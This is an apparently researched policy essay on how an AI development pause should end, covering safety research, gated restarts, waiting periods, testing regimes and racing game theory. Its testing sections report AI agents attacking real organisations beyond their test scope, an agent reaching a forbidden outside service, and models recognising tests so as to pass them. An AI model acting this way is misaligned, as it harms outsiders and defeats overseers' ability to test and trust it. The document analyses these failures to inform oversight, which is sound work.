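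This is still the strongest evidence against the claim that safety research would stall. Two years of such work could greatly reduce the known failures of existing models and give developers tested methods to apply as soon as development restarts. It would do much less about failures that only stronger models have, and a capability jump brings many of these.

### What the disagreement is worth in numbers

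In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could then take the lead.

Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would alone carry 57 times the permitted risk. Safety research must therefore halve the risk 5.8 times (2^5.8 is about 57). With all of a lab's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development normally takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no rule can both keep the risk within the permitted level and meet the deadline.

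He then looks for a plan that comes close to this limit. In it, the lab spends the first 12 months using all its computing power for safety. It then repeats the normal 18-month path at the normal pace, which by then takes only an eighth of its computing power, and uses the rest for safety. The lab can keep both promises this way as long as research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent at that minimum and 2 per cent at his assumed productivity.

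Gan compares the 8 per cent risk with 75 per cent at full speed. But the 75 per cent figure uses his assumed productivity, and at the lower productivity the same equations would give a full-speed risk nearer 88 per cent. The plan is expensive because customers get no service for 30 months. It also includes no capability jump after the pause. The lab has the chips to catch up but doesn't use them for that, so the low risk comes from restraint after the pause as well as from learning during it.

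These results depend on early lessons keeping their value. Gan also tries versions closer to Belrose and Stein-Perlman's views, in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb, half of what a lab learns at the start no longer applies by the end, or both. In these versions, the lab pauses for 12 months, moves its capability research to safety, and then follows the normal path with its usual small share of safety work. Full speed carries a 75 per cent risk in every row.

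| Productivity of research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Risk if the pause comes first | Best month to start the pause | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| 3 times | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Same | Half | 31% | 2.1 | 31% |
| 3 times | Half | 30% | 9.2 | 27% |

Even under the last row's assumptions, which are generous to the critics, pausing at once lowers the risk from 75 to 30 per cent. Waiting for better models lowers it by only three more points. Losing early knowledge raises the risk far more than the choice of date does. Gan doesn't consider cases where less than half of that knowledge survives, but his equations can cover them. If only a tenth survived to the end, an immediate pause would lower the risk to about 60 per cent. A pause becomes nearly worthless only if almost nothing carries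 over, and the experiments on larger models don't support so large a loss, at least for modest differences in size.

The monthly ceiling is much harder to meet. Under the first row's assumptions, the pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep the final models below the ceiling. (This figure matches the earlier minimum by coincidence and measures something else.) Under the last row's assumptions, the pause would have to last 35.5 months, but the deadline allows only 12. The required length roughly doubles because each month of early research counts for only half as much by the time the lab reaches its most dangerous models.

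Under those assumptions, even with a ceiling three times as high, the pause would have to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the lab pauses sooner, 12 months of research can't protect the final models, and if it pauses later, it has already exceeded the ceiling. Forecasts of capability and risk are nowhere near accurate enough for a regulator to time a pause within a window of just over two months.

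The answer depends partly on what people want from a pause. If they want a large cut in the total risk, even quite imperfect early safety work can be worthwhile. But to guarantee that the risk stays low in every month, they need to know how well early lessons carry over to stronger models, and nobody has measured that for anything as large as a two-year jump.

### Keeping some of the delay for later

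*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a model in which time for safety work is worth most late in development. Bostrom separates the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible from the period when such a system exists but nobody has released it widely. In the first period, safety improves at a moderate rate because researchers don't know the design of the system that will matter. Once they have the real system, they can run it under restrictions, probe it and use it to help with the work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then returns to the earlier moderate rate for several years before becoming very slow.

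Under a wide range of assumptions, the best policy in his model is a short pause soon after the system exists, often lasting months or a few years. In some cases it is even better to hurry through the first period to reach the second sooner.

His pause delays the release of a finished model, while an AI pause stops anyone from training one. Applied to a restart, his argument suggests splitting the delay. Researchers would use part of it before the restart to work on known failures and general methods, and save the rest for after the capability jump, when they can study the stronger model directly. That is better than using the whole delay before the restart, provided someone can still enforce a stop once the new model exists.

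It also requires that a finished model be safe to keep. In Bostrom's basic model, catastrophe can come only from the release, so people die of ordinary causes during the wait but the AI itself poses no danger. When he doubles everyone's risk of dying once AGI is possible, the best pause gets only a little shorter, but the doubling adds a risk of only about 0.2 per cent a month. In Gan's scenario, using the final model at full speed carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, nearly 300 times as much, which is why late pauses do harm there. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends heavily on whether a company can contain a dangerous model while its staff study it.

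The length of Bostrom's pauses also reflects whose interests he counts. He considers only people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. If x is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. Someone who also cared about future generations would probably accept much less risk and wait longer, but Bostrom does not work out that case. In a note at the head of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside the analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. He also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and says that choosing the best timeline overall would mean weighing other important factors. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people will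 quote it in favour of acceleration anyway, although the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

These objections concern the values behind the model more than its assumptions about how safety research will go. The windfall is one of those assumptions. It doesn't depend on whose lives count, but Bostrom has no data to estimate its size.

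He also lists ways a pause could backfire. These include the overhang, the lost chance to adapt to weaker systems, and the risk that a pause that comes too early will look pointless and lead people to refuse a later one that would have helped more.

A supporter of pausing replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail. On this view, a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and methods, and would end only when people broadly agreed that continuing was safe. Meanwhile, people would keep adapting to the AI they already have. The supporter conceded that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to be.

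The point about timing is persuasive, since the models available in 2026 can already do some of the research that Belrose expected to stall. The point about adaptation is half right, because people would get used to today's models but still meet several generations of new ones at once. The rest of the reply depends mainly on defining a pause as one that also freezes chips and methods. Such a pause would leave little to catch up on, but it would have to cover chip factories and research groups around the world, which is far more than a ban on large training runs. Governments that can manage only a ban on large training runs will still face a jump when it ends.

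## Whether tests prepared in advance are enough at the restart

A government that faces a capability jump at the end of a pause can still try to catch each dangerous model before it does harm, and it has the whole pause to prepare. Much of the preparation can be done without a new model, but some of the most important parts require one.

### What can be ready before the new models exist

A testing regime needs tests, testers with enough access to run them, thresholds for acting on the results, and an authority that can stop a model that fails. Anthropic proposed such a regime in June 2026, mainly for the US government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside testers would examine the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.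 A government agency could block or withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now moving too fast for laws that only require developers to publish their safety practices.

The power to stop is the easiest part to prepare. A legislature can create the agency and let it practise on existing models without knowing anything about the next ones. It can also decide who gets access, which has already caused trouble. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading companies admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would have an employee's level of access and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

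Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give evaluators full access. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not kept that promise, because they have intellectual property to hide. If a regulator waits until the week of the restart to argue with companies about access, it will lose testing time. During a pause, it can have that argument over models that already exist.

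Thresholds are harder to set in advance because they can go out of date during the pause. Anthropic's proposal covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But by Ho and colleagues' central estimates, after two years of better methods, developers could match a 10^25 model with about a thirty-fifth of the computing power, though their range for progress in methods puts the fraction anywhere from just under a third to less than a three-hundredth. A threshold set at the start of the pause could therefore miss models that its drafters meant to cover. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability instead.

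Testers can write tests for known dangers in advance, but not for abilities that nobody has predicted. It is less clear whether they can write good tests without new models to try them on. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that research alone could easily take decades to produce mature ways of managing AI risk. He expected faster progress if companies adopted rough rules early, noticed what went wrong and revised the rules, much as they do with their products.

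A pause removes part of what makes this work, because no new models arrive to expose the flaws. There is still time to run the whole procedure several times on old models, which would at least reveal slow access or a threshold nobody can measure. Karnofsky suggests judging companies by how often they revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. The same criteria could apply to a regulator's preparations during a pause.

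### A date or a series of gates

If the law behind a pause simply expires, developers are immediately free to train any model they can build, whatever the tests show. A gate is a rule that lets them take the next step in capability only after a model passes specified tests or a set period ends. The FAA applied something like a gate to the Boeing 737 MAX, keeping it grounded until Boeing met the agency's conditions.

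Suppose a regulator divides two years of missed progress into eight equal levels. At the usual pace, developers reach a new level every three months. If they catch up in six months instead, they reach one about every three weeks, and testers face four times as many levels a month.

If developers must stop for 90 days at each level before moving to the next, the eight waits take 720 days, or about two years, and progress returns to its ordinary pace. With 60-day waits, the total is 480 days, or about 16 months, so progress is one and a half times as fast as usual.

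This weakens one of the critics' main complaints. With 90-day gates, testers get as much time at each level as they would have had without a pause, on top of two years of preparation. However, developers reach the eighth level four years after the pause began instead of two.

The gates also don't use up the overhang, because chips and methods keep improving during the climb. If developers could in principle catch up fully, then at the eighth level 90-day gates would leave them two years behind what they could build, and 60-day gates would leave them 16 months behind. Lifting the gates at that point would allow another jump. A government that wants ordinary progress therefore has to keep its gates in place long after developers have passed the level they would have reached without the pause.

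Somebody must also define the levels. On Epoch's index, each would span about three and a half points. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures for how the perplexity of its models has fallen over the years and proposed that the industry use perplexity to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is convenient for spacing gates evenly because it has fallen fairly regularly.

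Dangers may not come at even intervals, however, because many abilities don't improve as smoothly as text prediction does. OpenAI's figures also describe models that have finished only the first stage of training, so they leave out abilities that a company adds later. A regulator would need gates triggered by particular abilities as well as by a general measure.

A gate that opens after a fixed time guarantees testers a minimum period to work, but it lets a bad model through unless someone has the power to stop it. If the gate opens only when a model passes, a badly designed test can keep it shut for years, and developers have a strong reason to argue for easier tests. Combining a minimum wait with tests the model must pass avoids the worst problems of each approach.

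### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He still opposes a full pause, so he did not design these rules for a restart, but two of them would work as conditions for proceeding.

One gate would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that the responsible agency could extend the wait. The other gate would let the authorities stop a model's training or use if it reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. Amodei also wants companies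 to assess risks when they start training a new model and when they start using it internally, not just when they release it.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a nuclear reactor's control rod. It would also give human researchers time to study each new model before that model helps create its successor.

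Anthropic has adopted weaker versions itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that it delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. After training each new model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable AI, though it may use the model for safety research in the meantime. Reuters sees the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace with its rivals.

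Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost laughably short. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks.

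Even the longer wait might achieve less than it appears to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put Amodei's rule into the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could accelerate its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because companies continue their research with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

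In the eight-level example, the same 60-day wait added up to 480 days because the example assumed that developers must finish each wait before moving to the next level. Amodei's rule restricts only one use of the new model. The rule might slow a post-pause jump even less than Gould and Bostock's figures suggest, because developers would get much of that jump from chips and methods they already had, without using the newest model.

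The wording of the rule can therefore matter as much as the number of days. The table shows how long developers would take to get through eight levels under different rules if they could otherwise do it in six months. Each time runs from the day the first model is finished to the day the eighth completes its wait.

| Rule | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model waits, but the waits can overlap | 6 months | 7 months | 8 months |
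| A model starts its wait only when the previous one has finished | 6 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| As above, and training stops during each wait | 9 months | 21 months | 29 months |

If the waits overlap, testers get the full 90 days with each model, but a new model still arrives every three weeks, so by the third month they would be testing about four at once. Starting each wait only after the previous one ends avoids this, but unless training also stops, developers can build up a stock of stronger, untested models that someone could steal or misuse.

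annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, argues for letting training continue. In this proposal, a developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, because stronger models may have problems that take longer to appear. If training had to stop too, annawang expects that developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and that methods would pile up unused and create an overhang. The first objection is fair. The second matters less after a long pause, when a large overhang exists already.

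The fingerprint also helps with verification, the weakest part of Anthropic's own measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic also disclosed one to investors in October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. A filed fingerprint gives an outsider a date to check, but it can't expose a model whose fingerprint was never filed. Evaluators inside the company would have to look for such models.

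### Limits that change with the evidence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). There is a theoretical case for flexible limits. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what rule a regulator should set when nobody yet knows whether a technology is safe.

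In their model, people learn about a technology as a firm scales it up and as time passes. Scaling up is risky because the firm can't reverse a step, while waiting delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good. Some side effects become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed, so neither kind of learning can fully replace the other.

The firm may know more than the regulator, and its interests differ from society's. It may capture an unusually large share of the gains if all goes well, or bear only part of the harm if it does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on the level of technology at each date, with

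penalty = 0 if the level is at or below the cap, and ∞ if it is above.

The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case outcome across all the private knowledge and incentives they assume the firm could have.

The proof begins with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. No rule can then do better than direct control by the regulator, so direct control sets an upper limit on what any rule can guarantee. The harder part is showing that a better-informed firm never leaves society worse off under the cap. Such a firm might go slower than the cap allows so that it can still stop if bad news arrives. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any caution it finds worthwhile also benefits society.

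A second result is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to switch. Many other rules look good at the start, but the regulator would later do better to replace them. A rule that the regulator has no reason to replace is useful for a restart, because whoever runs the gates may take office years after the law was written.

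On this account, a fixed restart date is a poor rule even when everybody knows about it. It removes the cap entirely on a day chosen before the evidence came in. Knowing the date gives people time to prepare, but the cap is removed whatever they learn in that time.

The theorems don't establish how slow the limit should be. If two years of study produced reassuring results, the best limit could even allow a large jump. The model also favors speed in one way, because it assumes that learning by doing takes no extra time. A firm can climb several levels within one period, while the regulator sees the evidence from each level immediately and can stop the climb. Real tests take weeks, so a regulator that borrows this rule still needs minimum waits so that evidence arrives before the next step.

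Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also contains only one firm, so no rival can overtake it. They sketch an extension in which a dangerous technology becomes safer over time, though more slowly at higher levels, and the adaptive cap remains the best rule. But the regulator must be able to trust its evidence. If an AI model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the regulator will raise the cap when it should lower it.

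### How prepared tests can fail

Tests can become too easy to measure stronger models. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours. METR could tell that the model was very capable, but not how much more capable a stronger one would be.

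During a pause, testers could write longer tasks and pay people to do them, since timing people doesn't require a new model. If AI progress fully caught up after a two-year pause, task length would grow by a factor of about 58, from 16 hours to about 930, or 23 weeks of full-time work for a person. Testers would need to start early, because each trial would take more than five months.

Running the tests after the restart would also take time. A model working day and night at human speed would need 39 days for one of these tasks. That is short enough for a 60-day wait but longer than the three weeks between levels of an ungated six-month climb. Models often work faster than people, so 39 days is probably too high, but testers also have to repeat the tasks and study the results.

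More time to prepare tests doesn't solve evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 5 per cent of realistic situations, and testers put it through 100 of them. If it can't tell tests from real use, its chance of passing them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of tests, and that chance rises to about 61 per cent. If it recognises 99 in 100, the chance is 95 per cent.

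Testers could make up for this by running about ten times as many tests in the second case and a hundred times as many in the third. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough, and testers would have to make the tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings or watch its behaviour in real use.

Preparing tests long in advance could make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Developers will train the first models after a pause partly on text written during it, which may include two years of published discussion about the tests. Testers can keep some tests secret, but then other researchers can't check whether those tests are any good.

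There is already some evidence that AI systems pay attention to how people score them. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This suggests that testers can't assume a model will approach a test as they intended, though it doesn't show that the agents behaved better when they thought someone was testing them.

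The same incident shows that a test can itself do harm. OpenAI had meant to keep some 1,200 agents isolated from one another, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies have more practice running such tests than any government. A test of hacking ability is also one of the first times a new model gets to act, so a mistake in the set-up can expose outsiders to the ability testers are trying to measure.

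A pause would help more with this problem than with evaluation awareness. Engineers could use existing models to test a laboratory's isolation, repair it and test it again, much as banks rehearsed the year-2000 date change. They still couldn't be sure the isolation would hold against a model far better at hacking than the ones they had tested it with.

Accidents can also interrupt testing. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted its external cyber evaluations, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. If capabilities rose over six months without gates, developers would pass a new level about every three weeks, even while testers were still repairing their equipment. A timed gate would have the same weakness unless its countdown paused whenever testing stopped.

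### The company halts of 2026

OpenAI's halts are the nearest thing so far to small rehearsals of a restart. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 20 September, 23 days later, an agent in a training run reached an outside service that it should not have been able to use. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. (The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in the summer instead.)

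The August halt shows that a company can stop a very expensive run, strengthen its controls and start again without a law requiring it to. But the new controls did not prevent another broadly similar failure. The September agent may have belonged to a different run, so the restart need not have caused the incident. But OpenAI had known since July that its agents might go beyond their assigned limits, and by September it still had not closed off every way for them to do so.

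The September incident is also encouraging, because OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped the run. A gate should work the same way when a test or monitor gives a bad result. OpenAI only needed a way to detect the problem and the willingness to stop, so it didn't have to predict this particular incident.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is better evidence for testing before release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, and the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the release. The July attack had shown testers what to look for, and they found it before the public could use the model. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

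But withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the risk from using it inside the company, where the July and September incidents began. The tests worked because the fault was familiar and appeared during testing. A model with an unfamiliar fault, or one that recognised the tests, could have passed. OpenAI also chose the threshold and judged the result itself, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if an outside agency wanted to block a model it considered safe.

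Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is a different kind of example, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters. This work was useful and didn't require a stronger model. The number alone doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

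None of these halts lasted long enough to test the main fear about a pause. At the recent pace on Epoch's index, a two-week halt amounts to about half a point of progress and a six-week halt to about 1.7 points at most, so tests that suited the models before such a halt will usually suit the ones just after it. A two-year pause could leave a gap of 28 to 30 points, and even the newest models that testers had practised on would be below it. In 2026 each company also stopped on its own while its rivals carried on, so none of them had to compete with all the others for a limited number of outside evaluators in the same few months.

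## How a known restart date affects racing

A pause that binds all developers ends for all of them on the same day, unlike the company halts of 2026. If the law set that date two years in advance, regulators and testers can prepare for it, but so can competing developers.

### Getting ready for the same day

A company that knows the restart date can order chips to arrive just before it. It can also use existing models to generate training data, try new methods at small scale and plan its first large run in detail. Without a date, it would have to keep all this ready for an unknown length of time, which would cost more. Stockpiling is hard to prevent. The AI Futures Project lists generating data early for later use among the biggest pitfalls of even one of its strictest options, which would make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.

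Each company stockpiles chips partly because it expects the others to. A company that reaches the restart date with half its rivals' chips will fall behind in the first weeks, when progress is fastest. So even companies that would prefer a slow restart prepare for a fast one, and the overhang grows.

If the pause allows laggards to train up to the level of the best existing model, the former leader also has less room to be careful after the restart. Suppose it was six months ahead when the pause began. It could then have tested a finished model for four weeks and still been about five months ahead. If the others have caught up by the restart, the same four weeks of testing would put it four weeks behind.

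A leader that waits those weeks also loses more ground during a fast climb. At nine times the old pace, a rival makes about eight months of ordinary progress in four weeks. Even a leader that kept its whole six-month lead through the pause could wait only about 20 days before a rival moving at that speed caught up.

The lost lead and the speed would do this harm even if nobody had known the date. A known date adds to the harm because every company can be ready on the first day. After a surprise restart, companies would probably begin at different times, as each gathered its chips and data, and the best prepared might have a lead of a few weeks.

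### The choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how a narrow lead affects caution when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

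A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead over the second team. Take an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It would then have almost a 30 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to the leader winning. The leader therefore cuts its precautions until the second team could win only by taking none at all, and that happens at 0.2.

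Suppose two labs have capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1. The winning lab has a capability of 1.2.

| What the winning lab knows | Its safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 0.6 | 40% |
| Its rival is at 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Its rival is at 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

Knowing the rival's capability can therefore remove the risk or double it. Averaged over all possible pairs of labs, the formulas give a risk of 33 per cent when each lab knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows its rival's. If the labs know neither capability, the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that more information could make a race more dangerous.

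Which of the first two cases is riskier depends on the parameter values. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each lab knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows the other's. More competitors make public knowledge more dangerous. With five labs instead of two, the risk rises from 42 to 67 per cent.

A pause that lets laggards catch up moves the leader from the second row of the table towards the third. The model contains no dates, so it can't show that announcing one is harmful. But if everyone has had two years to train up to the same legal limit, companies will know that their rivals are about level with them, and in this model that is the most dangerous thing to know. They may still not know who has the most chips or the best unpublished methods.

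The model also has no regulator. If a law held both labs to a safety level of 0.9, the more capable one would still win, and the risk would be 10 per cent however large its lead.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The state in front wins with probability

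1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the front-runner wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10.

As m rises without limit, the states' choices become the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In both models, enmity makes the race more dangerous, and states that don't know even their own capability take no more risk than states that do. The models differ on the effect of public knowledge when luck matters. Cutting corners then adds little to a state's chance of winning, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to try. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with strong enmity, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when m is above about 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of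 the time.

Information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers possible examples of both. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built up its own force quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented some of that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, however, sped up the space race by showing the United States that a rival was slightly ahead. The American satellite programme had been a low priority, but it put a satellite in orbit four months later. Other explanations also fit these cases, so they show how information could affect a race but don't test whether it does.

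Decisiveness is likely to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. The first training runs after a pause would mostly apply known methods to more chips, so a small advantage could matter a lot. Publishing each company's chip stocks might then intensify the race between nearly level companies, while persuading weak ones to stay out. A regulator that wants openness for safety reasons would also need to enforce minimum precautions.

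With a common starting day, several companies would also be training risky models in the same weeks, so a loser of the race, as well as the winner, could cause the disaster. The basic model counts only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's precautions matter as well, everyone takes less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit. In the version where states know nobody's capability and enmity is 0.9, giving the loser's precautions as much weight as the winner's can lower the safety level by 45 per cent.

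### Why cooperation can unravel before a known end

Suppose two companies choose each month whether to be cautious or to race. If both are cautious, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single month a company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Caution can still be the better choice if the companies expect to meet again, because each can threaten to race forever after the other's first breach. If the chance of another month is always p, lasting caution is worth 3/(1 − p) and a breach is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Caution is therefore at least as good as a breach when p is at least 1/2.

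In a known last month there is no future to protect, so both race. Since both can foresee this, the threat has no force in the month before, and they race then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, runs back to the first month. (People are less ruthless in experiments. In a related game, few of them defect at the first opportunity, as the theory says they should.)

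An outside enforcer can keep cooperation from unravelling, and so can doubt about when the end will come. Cooperation can also last if each side thinks the other might keep its word for as long as its rival does, because each side then has a reason to protect its good reputation until near the end.

A government can enforce a national pause with inspectors and heavy penalties, so the ban on training needn't break down as the restart date approaches. Voluntary commitments are at risk, such as promises to share safety findings or to keep staff on safety work. In the last months of the pause, each company will expect the others to move their best people to the coming training run. A treaty between governments is more vulnerable because no higher authority can enforce it, and each government may suspect the others of secretly starting early.

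The restart also need not be the last round of competition. The companies will still be competing a year later, so if the rules continue past the restart, a breach can still be penalized. The threat of a penalty stops working if companies believe the first few months will give one of them a permanent lead, because they then have little reason to care about later rounds, whether or not the restart date is announced.

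Reasoning backwards from the end sometimes favours restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each stops for good, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. If one more month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent but carry a 3 per cent risk of disaster, a firm whose rival has stopped would stop too. Knowing this, either firm can stop first and expect the other to follow.

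That requires each firm to see quickly that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, or the firms don't trust each other to be rational, both may race until disaster comes. Stopping is also irreversible in this model, but a company that halts training for two years can start again. The result therefore supports a permanent stop better than a pause with an end date.

Their second model, in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible development, and there is danger only when the best model is ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If λ is the effective risk of disaster from racing, then

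- lasting joint restraint is impossible if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β);
- either racing or restraint can take hold if λ is between that value and (1 − g)α;
- restraint can take hold but unconditional racing cannot if λ is above (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In that range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the threat of a future race can keep both firms slow. The game has no end date. The threat would still deter racing if both firms expected restraint to continue, but if they were sure that racing would begin on a fixed day anyway, it would weaken as that day approached.

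Hidden progress weakens the threat as well. When g is 0.5, a firm that develops at full speed for six months before its rival notices gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who track unreleased models.

### How foresight could reduce racing

Advance notice of the restart lets companies stockpile, but it also lets them and their governments agree on rules for the restart. An agreement may be easier to reach during the pause than after it, because no company yet knows whether it will lead.

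Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his model of a single laboratory to three competitors. When the three labs race, they take the same 18 months and run the same 75 per cent risk of catastrophe as his single lab at full speed. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. One lab that adopted the slow pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

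The size of this effect depends a good deal on how Gan set up the model. He assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so, which means competition has to account for whatever the other motives don't explain. The slow pace is also close to a halt, since by his equations labs would use less than 0.1 per cent of their computing power for capability research. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and it supports settling a binding rule for everyone before the restart rather than relying on a careful leader.

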